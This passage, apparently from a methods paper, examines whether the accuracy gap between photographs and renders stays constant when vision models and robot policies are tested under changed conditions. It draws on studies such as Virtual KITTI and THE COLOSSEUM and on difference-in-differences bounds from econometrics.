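Seeing some of the animals in every scene made the network worse at recognising the others in scenes where it had not seen them. The network probably learned a shortcut. If it has seen the museum with only ten of the animals, it can treat the museum as evidence for those ten. Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?*, found a similar weakness in networks trained on photorealistic renders and tested on new combinations. The task is like recognising a penguin in the desert after seeing penguins only in snow.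 Networks that convert an image directly into a representation usually did badly when trained from scratch and needed pretraining on much more data to improve.

A tester could check the crossed test by running it on a network trained on rendered cows only on grass and rendered camels only on sand. Such a network will very probably learn to use the ground to tell the animals apart. If the test finds no interaction even in that network, finding none in another model is only weak evidence that the other model ignores the ground.

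The added assumption is that training on renders teaches the network about objects and not about rendering faults. Suppose every mug in the training renders has an untextured inside. The network may learn that a blank grey disc means "mug" and score 95% on views from above. The tester would conclude that the renders are adequate and blame a photograph-trained model's failure on the view, when the blank inside was the cause. Testing on new meshes guards against memorising particular objects. Alcorn and colleagues trained an AlexNet that learned its own 30 objects but failed on most renders of new ones. However, new meshes don't help if they have the same rendering fault. The training images also need to cover the views in the test, so fine-tuning on front views alone, as Ruiz and colleagues did, is not enough.

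### A second renderer

The tester can also keep the model and the meshes and change the software. Both renderers try to imitate the same photographs, so the real contrast is the same for both, and any difference between the two rendered contrasts must be a difference in gap drift:

ΔR(renderer A) − ΔR(renderer B) = Δg(renderer B) − Δg(renderer A)

If moving the camera above a mug lowers a model's score by 35 points in a game engine and 20 in a path tracer, the two contrasts differ by 15 points, so at least one must be wrong by 7.5 points or more. The comparison doesn't show which. A simpler version uses a single program and raises its quality settings, such as the number of light paths or bounces.

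Agreement between two renderers is reassuring only if they have different faults. They usually load the same meshes and textures, so a mug with a blank base has a blank base in both. Because of such shared faults, both renderers could give a contrast of 35 points when the drop on photographs is 20.

Disagreement between two renderers can also mislead, because it is hard to make them draw the same scene. Alcorn and colleagues used a standard renderer and a second that let them compute how small changes in pose affect the classifier's output. They report that identical lighting values produced different lighting in the two, so they adjusted the second by eye. For the second renderer, they also had to divide the meshes into smaller triangles, from about 10,000 per object to 148,000 on average. Small differences remained, and they warn that results from the two are not directly comparable. In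 a lighting test, "lamp power 0.4" could produce dim light in one renderer and moderate light in the other. A difference between the contrasts would then reflect different factor values, not a fault in either renderer. One remedy is to put a plain grey ball in both scenes and adjust the lamps until its brightness matches.

### Sham edits

Medical researchers sometimes compare an operation with a sham operation that omits the active step. The equivalent for images is to pass a picture through the editing software without making the intended change. Any fall in accuracy then comes from the software's processing.

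In *ImageNet-E*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) report such a baseline for edited photographs. They used a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, to make the backgrounds of 4,352 animal photographs simpler or more complex. For the sham edit, the software added noise and removed it again without steering the background in either direction. The table shows how many points of accuracy four of the classifiers lost.

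| Model | Sham edit | Simpler background | More complex background | Complex minus sham | Complex minus simpler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2.0 | 7.3 | 13.4 | 11.4 | 6.1 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 1.9 | 7.8 | 8.4 | 6.5 | 0.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.7 | 3.8 | 4.9 | 4.2 | 1.1 |
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 4.9 | 11.6 | 15.3 | 10.4 | 3.7 |

Damage from the sham edit makes up almost a third of CLIP's loss on complex backgrounds, although Li and colleagues call it negligible next to the effects of the real edits. Subtracting it changes CLIP's loss from larger than ResNet-50's to smaller.

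Subtracting the sham result assumes that the real edit does the same incidental damage as the sham edit. This may not hold, because steering the background pushes the image further from the original. The researchers expected simple backgrounds to make objects easier to see, yet every model in the table lost more accuracy on the simpler backgrounds than on the sham images. The models may have lost useful context, or the steering may have damaged the images in a way that the sham edit does not.

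The last column offers a different control, since the software steered the background in both cases. If the incidental damage is equal in both directions, making the background complex instead of simple lowered EfficientNet-B3's score by only 0.6 points. Its 8.4-point loss would then be very weak evidence about the effect of complexity.

The sham edit also doesn't cover changes to the object's size or position. For those, the software erases the object, fills in the hole, which can leave visible traces, and then puts the object back. A matching sham would return the object to its original place at its original size, but Li and colleagues report none. ResNet-50 lost 21.3 points when the object shrank to 5% of the image. The position test has a better baseline because it started from the shrunken images. ResNet-50 lost 26.5 points in that test, so moving the object added about 5 points to the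 loss from shrinking it.

With renders, a sham edit is useful only if it repeats the step that might do harm. Turning a mesh through a full circle gives back the same image and checks little beyond the software. For a texture test like Leclerc and colleagues' animal skins, a better sham would be to remove the mug's own surface and wrap it back on with the tool that applied the crocodile skin. If the wrapping stretches the pattern over the handle, the sham mug will have the same distortion. But stretching doesn't show on a plain white glaze, so a white sham mug would look normal even if the same distortion ruined the crocodile skin.

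Some researchers inspect the edited images instead. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, compared classifiers' internal states on pairs of images with and without a visual cue, and discarded pairs with obvious editing artifacts. Inspection removes the worst images, but it can't measure how much the remaining artifacts affect a network. Wang and Lu also kept only the pairs in which removing the cue lowered the classifier's score for its original answer by at least a set amount. This rule suits their purpose of following cues that the classifier uses, but in a stress test it would favour pairs in which editing damage had lowered the score.

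## Matched photographs and renders as a test of a constant gap

A control comparison inside a simulator can cancel some rendering faults, but it can't measure how much the rendering gap changes, because it uses no photographs. Measuring that change requires all four accuracies (P0, P1, R0 and R1) for the same model.

Several studies have tested models on both photographs and renders. Most report something other than drift, such as how often a model gives the same answer to a photograph and its render, or how closely scores in the two settings correlate. Either measure can be high even when the gap changes a lot.

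### Photographs that the classifier had already failed

To check the quality of their 3D models, Alcorn and colleagues searched the internet for photographs of the exact real counterparts of 17 objects, such as a 2014 Mercedes coupé. They erased the object from each photograph, filled the hole with matching background, and rendered the 3D model into the empty scene in the same pose. Inception-v3's top prediction was the same for the photograph and the render in 40 of the 56 pairs (71.43%).

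This figure counts matching labels, so two identical mistakes count as agreement. It is also only weak evidence about the size of the gap. Accuracy was 29 points higher on photographs if the classifier was right about the photograph and wrong about the render in all 16 mismatched pairs, but there was no gap if the mismatches went equally in both directions. The researchers didn't divide the pairs by pose, so the figure provides no evidence about drift. The 56 renders also came from their second renderer, not the one they used for the random-pose test.

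Another set of pairs is a closer test of a constant gap because it separates ordinary views from unusual ones. Alcorn and colleagues collected 150 photographs that Inception-v3 had misclassified, five for each of their 30 main objects, and made a matching render of each. The classifier misclassified 98.3% of the renders matched to unusual-looking photographs, compared with about 55% of those matched to photographs that looked like typical ImageNet pictures.

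Accuracy on these photographs is zero in both groups, so at face value the gap drifts by 43 points, from about −45 for ordinary views to −2 for unusual ones. Some drift in this direction is plausible. The vision model may misclassify a photograph of a bus in an ordinary pose because of odd paint or a reflection that the clean 3D model lacks, but it may misclassify a bus lying on its side in either kind of image.

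But the researchers chose these photographs because the classifier had failed on them, and that choice can produce the same pattern without any drift. Suppose there is no rendering gap, so that accuracy is a on photographs and on renders alike, and the answers to a photograph and its render have a correlation of ρ. A fraction a(1 − a)(1 − ρ) of all pairs then combine a wrong photograph with a right render. Dividing by 1 − a, the fraction of photographs that fail, gives

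share of renders right, given a wrong photograph = a(1 − ρ)

If accuracy is 80% on ordinary views and 3% on unusual ones, and the correlation is 0.44 for both, a new image of the same scene corrects 45% of the failures on ordinary views and 1.7% of those on unusual ones. These shares match the published figures, even though the example assumes a gap of zero for both kinds of view. A classifier that usually recognises a view fails on it mostly for incidental reasons, which a new image may not repeat. A new image is therefore much more likely to correct those failures than failures on a view the classifier almost never recognises.

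Alcorn and colleagues also filmed four real objects, including an umbrella and a street sign, from strange angles and extracted frames that Inception-v3 misclassified. These frames show that real objects can cause such failures, but the researchers again kept only the failures, so we can't calculate an accuracy to compare with the renders. A clean estimate would require collecting photographs from both ordinary and strange angles before running the classifier on any of them, and keeping the successes as well as the failures.

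### Recreating renders in a real room

Leclerc and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, from renders to photographs. They built a 3D model of a studio room, rendered scanned objects in it in many positions and orientations, and chose ten scenes for each object, five that ResNet-18 had classified correctly and five that it had not. They then recreated each scene in the real room, using a phone app that laid the render over the camera's view, and photographed it. ResNet-18 was right on both the render and the photograph, or wrong on both, in 85% of cases.

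That is strong evidence that many failures found in the renders were real. Agreement was lower for metal objects such as the hammer and the drill than for the bowl, the mug and the sandal, but each object had only ten scenes, so a difference of 20 points is only two scenes. The researchers had improved the shine and roughness of the scans' textures by hand, so agreement might be lower for unadjusted scans.

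However, the gap can vary even when agreement is 85%. For example, 100 recreated scenes, 50 seen from the side and 50 from above, might produce 15 disagreements. If all 15 occur in views from above, with the model right on the photograph and wrong on the render, the gap is zero from the side and 30 points from above. The gap can also be constant when agreement is poor. If the model's results for the two images differ in 40 of the 100 scenes, and at each angle it is right only on the photograph in half of those scenes and only on the render in the other half, the gap is zero at both angles.

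A steady level of agreement can even imply that the gap changes. Let a now be the share of correct renders whose photographs are also correct, and b the share of wrong renders whose photographs are also wrong. Accuracy on photographs is then

P = aR + (1 − b)(1 − R)

so if a and b are the same at both factor values,

P1 − P0 = (a + b − 1)(R1 − R0)

Half of the renders that Leclerc and colleagues chose were correct, so the 85% agreement is the average of a and b, and a + b − 1 is 0.7. A 70-point fall on renders, from 90% to 20%, would therefore correspond to a 49-point fall on photographs, and the gap would grow by 21 points. We can't use this calculation as a correction, because a and b probably change with the view. When a photograph failed in Alcorn and colleagues' data, the matching render also failed about 55% of the time for ordinary views and 98.3% of the time for unusual ones.

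A direct test would have needed a different choice of scenes. The researchers picked scenes by whether ResNet-18 classified the renders correctly, which fixed accuracy on the renders at 50%, and they varied position and orientation together. Choosing ten side views and ten views from above at random would have given all four scores.

### Gaps that change sign between objects

Leclerc and colleagues' accuracies by class show how much the gap can vary between objects, although the photographs aren't matched to the renders.

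| Object | Photographs, % | Renders, % | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball | 66.0 | 100.0 | −34.0 |
| Lemon | 76.0 | 100.0 | −24.0 |
| Drill | 40.0 | 63.3 | −23.3 |
| Banana | 82.0 | 96.8 | −14.8 |
| Golf ball | 82.0 | 95.0 | −13.0 |
| Hammer | 54.0 | 65.6 | −11.6 |
| Mug | 42.0 | 13.4 | +28.6 |
| Bowl | 84.0 | 17.5 | +66.5 |

The gap averages only −3.2 points across these eight objects, but it ranges from 34 points in favour of renders to 66.5 points in favour of photographs, so the small average doesn't show that rendering hardly matters. Part of this range comes from the mismatch between the images rather than from rendering, and the single 3D bowl may be unusual.

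These numbers show which objects are likely to cause drift, but they can't measure the drift itself because they cover only one value of the factor. Accuracy is already near zero on the rendered bowl and at 100% on the rendered baseball, so it can barely fall on the first and can't rise on the second. A drift averaged over all the objects would mix the effects of these limits with any real rendering faults.

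### Cloned scenes with one score missing

Another approach is to copy a real scene, check that a model scores about the same on the copy, and then change the copy. *Evaluation of Image Features Using a Photorealistic Virtual World* (Kaneva, Torralba and Freeman, 2011) did this with the Statue of Liberty. It tested descriptors, the numerical summaries of small image patches that software compares to find the same point in two pictures. The score is roughly the chance that a descriptor rates a true match as closer than a false one.

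Four descriptors ranked in the same order on photographs and on renders of the statue. The best, DAISY, scored 0.953 on photographs and 0.959 on renders, and the worst, HOG, scored 0.885 and 0.896. The gap, photograph score minus render score, was small but varied by descriptor, from −0.003 to −0.011. SIFT, a widely used descriptor, therefore led HOG by 0.062 on photographs and 0.054 on renders. The researchers suggest that photographs may have scored slightly lower because of errors in matching the real patches.

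Kaneva and colleagues then varied the time of day and the camera angle, but only in renders. The photographs of the statue also vary in light and angle, but not in a controlled way, so they provide P0 but no P1. The small gaps support the ranking of descriptors on a general mix of views, but they don't show that moving the sun or the camera would degrade each descriptor as quickly in photographs as in renders.

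Gaidon, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Virtual Worlds as Proxy for Multi-Object Tracking Analysis*, cloned five driving videos from KITTI in a game engine. They placed the virtual cars and camera at their recorded positions, and added trees, buildings and side roads by hand. The dataset, Virtual KITTI, also includes versions with the camera turned by 15 degrees and others with different light or weather. One car-tracking system scored 81.7% on the real videos and 82.2% on the clones, and another scored 85.9% and 86.0%. The score starts at 100% and loses points for missed cars, false alarms and confused identities.

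So P0 and R0 were almost equal, and the researchers measured R1 for every change. They had no real videos of the same drives in fog or at sunset, so P1 is missing for every change. They argue that because the gap is small, the clones can be used to measure the effect of weather. That conclusion requires the gap to stay small in bad weather. There is reason to doubt this for rain, because the simulated rain was a simple particle effect that left out how drops on a camera bend light.

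The gap at the reference condition is small partly because Gaidon and colleagues tuned each tracker's settings for every pair of videos to raise both scores and shrink the difference between them. A less directly tuned measure is the share of cars that a tracker followed for at least 80% of their time in view. For the first tracker, this share averaged 73.9% on real videos and 63.9% on clones. The researchers attribute this difference mainly to inconsistent human labelling of partly hidden cars in the real videos.

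### The same clones in a newer renderer

Cabon, Murray and Humenberger (2020), in *Virtual KITTI 2*, rendered the same scenes again with a newer version of the game engine, leaving the shapes and the cars' paths unchanged. One tracker averaged 90.1% on both the real videos and the older clones. When they tuned it to the newer clones instead, it averaged 91.5% on the real videos and 91.2% on the newer clones. The two renderers look equally good when judged only at the reference condition. The table shows how many points each change from that condition raised or lowered the tracker's score on the clones.

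| Change | Older renderer | Newer renderer |
|---|---|---|
| Camera 15° right | −1.3 | −1.1 |
| Camera 30° right | −3.1 | −1.3 |
| Camera 15° left | −0.5 | −1.1 |
| Camera 30° left | −3.2 | −2.7 |
| Overcast | −4.5 | −0.3 |
| Morning | −6.4 | −0.9 |
| Sunset | −7.5 | −2.5 |
| Rain | −29.8 | −16.5 |
| Fog | −72.8 | −79.6 |

Fog and rain are the two worst conditions in both columns, but the sizes of the effects differ, as does the order of the other conditions. With the older renderer, every change of light hurt performance more than any turn of the camera, while with the newer one, overcast skies and morning light hurt it less than any turn.

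If both versions had shown the same rain to the same tracker, at least one of the two drops would be wrong by 6.6 points or more. Cabon and colleagues warn that the two versions are hard to compare because they implement the conditions so differently. The tracker's settings also differed, which is why its score on the same real videos rose from 90.1% to 91.5%. Still, a tester who had checked only the reference condition would have accepted either renderer, then reported that morning light lowers the score by 6.4 points or 0.9, depending on the renderer.

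In a separate test, Cabon and colleagues published all four scores needed to calculate drift, if we treat the street scene as the factor. A network called SfmLearner estimated distances from single images in two of the unmodified scenes. The scores are its average absolute errors, so lower is better.

| | Scene 1 | Scene 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real video | 4.13 | 2.90 | −1.23 |
| Older clone | 4.40 | 5.10 | +0.71 |
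| Newer clone | 4.18 | 6.95 | +2.76 |

The error on the newer clone is only 0.05 higher than on the real video in scene 1, but 4.05 higher in scene 2. Moving from scene 1 to scene 2 makes the task easier in the real videos and harder in both clones, and no change of scale can remove this reversal. The newer renderer also did better than the older one in scene 1 but worse in scene 2, so better graphics did not reliably reduce the gap.

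The two scenes differ in far more than one controlled property, and some of the drift may come from content rather than appearance. People placed the background by hand, so buildings may stand at different distances in the clone and in the real street. Still, the result clearly shows that the gap can be close to zero in one scene and large in another, even with the same network and software.

### The same changes made to a real robot

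Robotics researchers have more reason to measure the missing score, because they can change a lamp or a tablecloth in the laboratory. In *THE COLOSSEUM*, Pumacay, Krishna and colleagues (2024) defined 14 changes to simulated robot tasks, including changes to the colour and size of objects, the colour of the light and the position of the camera. They recreated four of the tasks with a real arm and 3D-printed copies of the simulated objects, then applied matching changes.

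This experiment has all four scores, but they come from two models. The researchers trained PerAct, a network that turns camera images into arm movements, once on real demonstrations and once on simulated ones. The difference between real and simulated success therefore combines the rendering gap with any differences between the two trained networks and between real and simulated physics.

With the scene unchanged, success rates differed by 6.67 points. They differed by less than 5 points under each of five changes: object texture, light colour, table colour, table texture and added clutter. The gap therefore moved by between 1.7 and 11.7 points in each case, depending on which side was ahead. This is a useful limit on drift, but a loose one if the effect under study is a 10-point drop.

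Pumacay and colleagues give figures for the real-world effects of two other changes. Changing the colour of the object the robot had to handle cut success in the real world by 82.6%, apparently relative to the unchanged scene, and changing its size raised success by 4.34%. Another simulated PerAct, which they trained on all 20 tasks, allows a rough comparison. Its average success on the same four tasks fell from 37% to 16% when the colour changed, a relative loss of 57%, and from 37% to 35% when the size changed, a relative loss of 5%.

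Colour mattered far more than object size in both settings, but its effect was larger on the real robot. The real robot kept 17% of its successes, while the simulated one kept 43%. The difference in training may explain some of this gap. The small average effect of object size in simulation is misleading, because success at setting up a chess piece fell from 44% to zero while success at sliding a block rose from 24% to 68%.

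### What a correlation leaves out

Pumacay and colleagues' main evidence that simulation matches reality is R², the share of variation in one set of scores that a linear fit on the other explains. They calculated it separately for each change, using success rates from individual tasks and runs. R² was between 0.74 and 0.94 for seven changes and between 0.46 and 0.52 for three others, including table texture.

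Table texture was also among the changes for which real and simulated success differed by less than 5 points on average. So the averages can nearly match while the results for individual tasks correlate only moderately. Conversely, if simulated success were exactly 30 points below real success on every task under one change and 10 points above it on every task under another, R² would be 1 for both, even though the gap had shifted by 40 points.

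R² also does not show the direction of a relationship, which an additional test in the paper unintentionally demonstrates. Both settings in this test were real. The researchers applied combinations of changes to their laboratory set-up, then ran the robot in realistic scenes, such as a workbench, with similar changes. Each average below comes from five trials of ten attempts.

| Changes combined | Laboratory, % | Realistic scene, % | Difference, points | R² |
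|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clutter, object size | 24 | 12 | 12 | 0.75 |
| Clutter, light colour | 64 | 46 | 18 | 0.01 |
| Clutter, object size, light colour, table texture | 36 | 20 | 16 | 0.83 |

Pumacay and colleagues take the high values in the first and last rows as evidence of a strong correlation. Recalculating from the published trials gives correlations of −0.87, −0.10 and −0.91, so trials with more success in the laboratory were paired with trials with less success in the realistic scene. These correlations mean very little, because five repeats of the same condition have no natural pairing. The averages are more informative and more encouraging. The three combinations rank in the same order in both settings, and the gap between settings stays between 12 and 18 points, a drift of at most 6.

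### Rankings in learned simulators

Recent robot studies often replace the renderer with a video model, a network that generates what the camera would see after each movement of the arm. In *RoboWorld*, Jeon and Ye (2026) report a correlation of 0.989 between scores from such a simulator and scores from real robots, across tasks and environments, and a rank correlation of 0.970. A simulator like this can be used with some confidence to choose between robot policies (the networks that control the arm). But a simulator whose scores were always half the real ones would have a correlation of 1 and would still show every drop in score at half its real size.

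*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) compares real and predicted success for several policies, separately for scenes with a new background, small or large distracting objects, and a new object to handle. The correlation was strong for backgrounds and distractors. With new objects, all the policies succeeded so rarely that they were harder to tell apart.

Each of these correlations compares policies under one kind of change, so, like R², it can't show whether the gap is larger under one change than another. Hypothetical success rates show the same problem for a single factor.

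| | Bright room | Dark room | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A, real robot | 80% | 40% | −40 |
| Policy B, real robot | 60% | 20% | −40 |
| Policy A, simulated | 70% | 65% | −5 |
| Policy B, simulated | 50% | 45% | −5 |

Because the drift is equal for both policies, the simulator ranks them correctly in both rooms and reproduces the 20-point difference between them, but it misses almost all of the effect of darkness.

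*Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (2025) reports a pattern of this kind in its video simulator, which tended to underestimate how well policies did with familiar actions and overestimate how well they did with unfamiliar ones, though it still ranked the policies correctly. The gap (real minus simulated performance) was positive in familiar cases and negative in unfamiliar ones. If a change to the scene pushes a robot into unfamiliar movements, such a simulator will make the change look less harmful than it is.

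Ranking factors is separate from ranking policies. A constant gap preserves the size of every effect and therefore the order of the factors, but the order can stay the same even when the sizes change. A simulator that halves every drop still identifies the most harmful factor, which may be all a tester needs to decide what to photograph next, although the tester can't use it to estimate how many errors to expect.

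To measure the sizes, researchers need real results for one change at a time. *RoboSnap* (2026) describes six such changes to a real robot's workspace: moving the target object by about 10 cm, adding cubes and fruit to the table, turning off the room light, covering the table with a cloth, moving the camera, and starting the arm from a different position. Each change started from the same set-up, so each provides a real contrast, P1 − P0. Researchers could get the other two scores by making the same six changes in a simulated copy of the workspace and running the same policy there without retraining it. The lighting test would need the most care, because the virtual lamps and camera exposure would have to match what the real camera recorded with the light off.

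## How much change in the gap a finding can survive

A tester who can photograph some changed conditions usually can't photograph all of them. Suppose a camera starts 60 degrees above a table of household objects and swings down in steps of 30 degrees. After two steps it is level with the objects, and after three it looks up at them from below. The first three positions are easy to photograph, but the last needs a glass table. The scores below are invented.

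| Camera swing | Photographs, % | Renders, % | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (reference) | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| 30° | 88 | 66 | 22 |
| 60° | 85 | 62 | 23 |
| 90° | unknown | 50 | unknown |

Accuracy on renders falls by 12 points in the last step. The tester has only three measured gaps from which to judge how much of that fall would also occur in photographs.

### A test that finds no drift

The lack of a significant difference between the measured gaps doesn't show that the gap stays constant, though it is tempting to assume so. Economists often make the same assumption about parallel trends when they compare two groups over several periods before a new law and go ahead if the trends don't differ significantly.

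Roth's *Pre-test with Caution* (2022) showed that passing such a test can prove little. Roth took 12 papers from leading economics journals and simulated data as precise as theirs, with a steadily growing difference between the two groups. In the worst case, a trend that the test caught only half the time produced a bias larger than the paper's estimated effect, and the usual 95% confidence interval contained the true effect only 24% of the time. None of the 12 papers discussed how large a difference in trends its data could rule out.

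Tests on images have the same problem. Measuring gap drift takes four accuracies, and each adds its own random error. If all four are near 70% and come from independent sets of n images, the standard error of the drift is √(4 × 0.7 × 0.3 / n). To detect a 5-point drift with 80% power at the 5% level, the tester needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 4 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.05² ≈ 2,600

images in each of the four sets. With 400 images per set, the test would miss a 5-point drift about four times in five.

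Pairing also reduces the number of objects needed here. Suppose the tester photographs each object at both angles and makes a matching render of each photograph. If the model's four answers for an object all correlate with one another at 0.5, the requirement halves to about 1,300 objects. At 0.8, it falls to roughly 530.

Proceeding only when the test passes can also distort the result. In Roth's simulations, the samples that passed were often ones where chance had hidden the trend, and the same chance errors inflated the estimated effect. For the first period after the change, this increased the original bias by as much as 103%.

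The distortion should be milder for renders because the drift between 30 and 60 degrees and the render drop from 60 to 90 degrees share only one accuracy, the render accuracy at 60 degrees. If that accuracy is too high by chance, the gap at 60 degrees looks too small, which helps the test to pass, and the drop to 90 degrees looks too large. Suppose the gap really grows by 5 points per step and each set has 400 images. The render drop then overstates the real drop by 5 points on average, and by about 5.4 points among samples that pass. Selection adds only about 0.4 points, so the test's low power is a much bigger worry.

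### Asking whether the drift is small

The usual test assumes no drift and looks for evidence against it, so a small, noisy study passes easily, while a very large one may fail over a drift too small to matter. Bilinski and Hatfield (2018), in *Nothing to See Here?*, reviewed 51 difference-in-differences papers in two medical journals. In 18 of them, the researchers tested for different slopes and took a p-value above 0.05 to mean the trends were parallel. Another 27 relied on looking at a plot.

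Bilinski and Hatfield recommend an equivalence test, which assumes that the drift is at least as large as some margin δ, in either direction, unless the data show otherwise. At the 5% level, the test passes if the whole 90% confidence interval for the drift lies between −δ and δ.

Suppose the estimated drift is 1 point with a standard error of 4, and the margin is 5 points. The drift is not significant in the ordinary test. The 90% interval runs from −5.6 to 7.6, so the equivalence test correctly fails, because the data are consistent with a drift of 7 points. With a standard error of 2, the interval would run from −2.3 to 4.3 and the test would pass. Even if there is no drift at all, the equivalence test needs about 2,900 independent images per set to have an 80% chance of passing.

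The margin should depend on the finding being tested. Bilinski and Hatfield estimate the effect twice, once assuming parallel trends and once allowing the trends to differ, and test whether the two estimates are close enough. In the camera example, a constant gap implies a real drop of 12 points. The measured gap grew by an average of 1.5 points per step, and if that growth continues, the real drop is 10.5 points. The tester would then check whether the data rule out a difference between these estimates large enough to change the conclusion.

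In *In Defense of the Pre-Test*, Mikhaeil and Harshaw (2025) use a margin to decide whether to extrapolate. They assume that if the earlier violations of parallel trends are below a level chosen in advance as acceptable, the later ones will be no worse. If the earlier violations are too large, the researcher reports no estimate. Their confidence intervals remain valid in large samples after the data have passed the test, which answers one of Roth's objections. In a reanalysis of a reform in Vietnam, they gave estimates for cultural programmes and tap water but none for agricultural centres, where the earlier trends differed too much. A tester could use the same rule to decide when a renderer needs repair before interpreting scores on its images.

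### Bounds on the unmeasured drift

Rambachan and Roth (2022), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, drop the yes-or-no decision. They ask what follows if the violation in each unseen step is at most M times the largest one measured. For images, the assumption is

|change in gap over an unseen step| ≤ M × largest change in gap over a measured step

The measured steps were 2 points and 1 point, so the gap can change by at most 2M points between 60 and 90 degrees. The 12-point render drop is the real drop plus the growth in the gap, so the real drop is between 12 − 2M and 12 + 2M points.

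| M | Gap at 90°, points | Real drop, points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 | 12 |
| 1 | 21 to 25 | 10 to 14 |
| 2 | 19 to 27 | 8 to 16 |
| 3.5 | 16 to 30 | 5 to 19 |
| 6 | 11 to 35 | 0 to 24 |

The breakdown value is the M at which the data no longer support a conclusion. It is 6 for the conclusion that accuracy on photographs falls at all, because the gap would have to grow by 12 points in one step to account for the whole drop. It is 3.5 for the stronger claim that accuracy falls by more than 5 points. A reader who thinks M = 2 is generous can accept both conclusions, and one who suspects a serious fault in the meshes can see how large its effect would have to be to undermine each of them.

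The bounds widen with distance from the last photograph. With M = 1, the gap could change by 4 points over two unseen steps. The bounds also depend on the size of the steps. Suppose the gap stayed at 20 points up to 20 degrees and jumped to 22 at 30 degrees. A tester who measured every 10 degrees would still find a largest change of 2 points in one step, but would have three unseen steps instead of one. With M = 1, the real drop would be between 6 and 18 points, and the breakdown value would fall from 6 to 2.

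The choice of scale also affects the estimated size of the drop, but it has much less effect on the finding that accuracy falls. In log-odds, the measured gaps are 1.35, 1.33 and 1.25, so the gap shrinks instead of growing. With M = 1 on that scale, accuracy on photographs from below would be 76–79%, a drop of 6 to 9 points, compared with the earlier 10 to 14. The breakdown value for any fall at all changes only from 6 to 5.8.

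Rambachan and Roth also offer restrictions for other kinds of violation. If the gap changes smoothly, as it might when blur increases with distance, the tester can assume a limit on how much its slope changes. The last measured slope was 1 point per step. If the slope changes by at most 1 point, the gap grows by 0 to 2 points and the real drop is 10 to 12 points.

Knowing the direction of a fault can help even more. In a test of dim light, for example, missing sensor noise shrinks the gap. If no other fault has the opposite effect, the real drop in accuracy is at least as large as the drop on renders, and no value of M can overturn the finding that accuracy falls. But ruling out an opposite effect is a strong claim without evidence about the other faults.

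Factors such as background have no natural order, so they have no steps. The tester can measure how much the gap changes between the reference background and several others, and use the largest change as the yardstick. In the robot experiment by Pumacay and colleagues, the gap may have shifted by as much as 11.7 points under one of five changes to the scene. With M = 1, a tester using that yardstick could not confirm a drop of 10 points under a sixth change.

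### Adding sampling error

The table treats the measured gaps as exact. If each accuracy were measured on 400 independent images, each change in the gap would have a standard error of about 4 points, so the observed 2 points could easily be noise. Even if the gap were constant, noise alone would make the larger of the two measured changes average more than 4 points. In another sample, both changes might be near zero by chance, which would make the bounds far too narrow.

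Rambachan and Roth's method tests each possible value of the real effect against the estimates and forms a confidence set from the values it cannot reject under the chosen M. The software, *HonestDiD*, needs the estimates and their covariance matrix. A tester can enter −3 and −1, the gaps at 0 and 30 degrees relative to the gap at 60, then the render drop of 12, along with a covariance matrix clustered by object.

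In *HonestDiD*'s example, an expansion of public health insurance raised coverage among low-income adults. The interval for the first-year effect is 1.7 to 7.2 percentage points with M = 1, and it just includes zero with M = 2. Rambachan and Roth report a similar breakdown value, about 2, for the finding that a French tax cut raised restaurant profits. The camera example's value of 6 is higher, but it ignores sampling error. A fair comparison would use the M at which the full confidence set first includes zero.

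Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026) warn in *Difference-in-Differences Designs* that practice can become ad hoc once a study has more than two groups and two periods. A test with several angles goes beyond that simple case, and the tester is free to choose the steps, the scale and the restriction. If the tester chooses them before seeing the scores from below, they can't pick whichever version gives the highest breakdown value.

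### Faults that appear all at once

These bounds can fail because the gaps at moderate angles may not predict the gap at extreme ones. The underside of a mug is visible only from below the table, so a missing texture there doesn't affect the first three gaps. In an earlier example, bad undersides on 30% of the mugs widened the gap by 15 points. Here that would take an M of 7.5, which is above the breakdown value, and accuracy on photographs would actually rise by 3 points. Measuring the gap every 5 degrees down to table level would not have detected the problem.

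Economists face the same difficulty. Rambachan and Roth point out that the French tax cut came during the 2009 recession, when shocks to restaurants may have been larger than in earlier years. Choosing a value of M makes the assumption explicit, but the earlier data can't show which value is right.

*Beyond Pretrends* (Leavitt, 2026) identifies a related problem with Rambachan and Roth's bounds. Their width depends only on the earlier differences in trends, so it stays the same even when the comparison group suddenly breaks from its own earlier pattern. Leavitt's alternative compares the latest change in that group with every earlier change in both groups, and multiplies the largest discrepancy by M. Here the renders lost 12 points in the last step, after losing 4 in each of the two earlier steps. The photographs lost 2 and 3 in those earlier steps. The largest discrepancy is therefore 12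 − 2 = 10 points, so with M = 1 the real drop is between 2 and 22 points, and the breakdown value is only 1.2.

This seems harsh for a stress test, which looks for conditions where accuracy suddenly collapses. A real collapse widens Leavitt's bounds as much as a fault in the renderer does. Leavitt accepts this, explaining that wider bounds make the conclusion depend more on parallel trends without making parallel trends less plausible. A large difference between the two breakdown values gives a tester good reason to inspect the renders where the sudden drop occurs.

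### Setting the bound from the renders themselves

One way to handle abrupt faults is to base the bound on the renders at the extreme angle. Rambachan and Roth encourage researchers to use outside knowledge in this way. In a study of how teachers' bargaining rights affected their pupils' later employment, they translated M into the change in teaching quality that would produce it.

A tester could inspect every object from below and count the bad undersides. If 2 of 40 objects have one, that fault can change accuracy on renders by at most 5 points, even if it reverses the answer for both. Allowing another 2 points for gradual drift, as with M = 1, leaves a real drop of at least 5 points. But people may overlook fine flaws that mislead a network. Inspecting only a sample of a large collection gives even less assurance, because even if none of 40 randomly chosen objects has a bad underside,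 about 7% of the rest could.

The tester could instead measure image error, for example by comparing each render with a much slower, higher-quality one. The tester could then add errors of the same size to photographs taken from moderate angles and measure how much accuracy drops. The comparison detects faults in the software but not in the mesh, because both renders use the same mesh. Errors of equal size can also do very different amounts of harm, as the bumps did to Sudhakar and colleagues' pitcher and pudding box.

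The render audits described earlier (the one in *PUG* and those by Alcorn, Leclerc, Ruiz, Galella and their colleagues) could not have calculated bounds from measured drift, because none of them measured the rendering gap on unselected photographs at several values of one factor.

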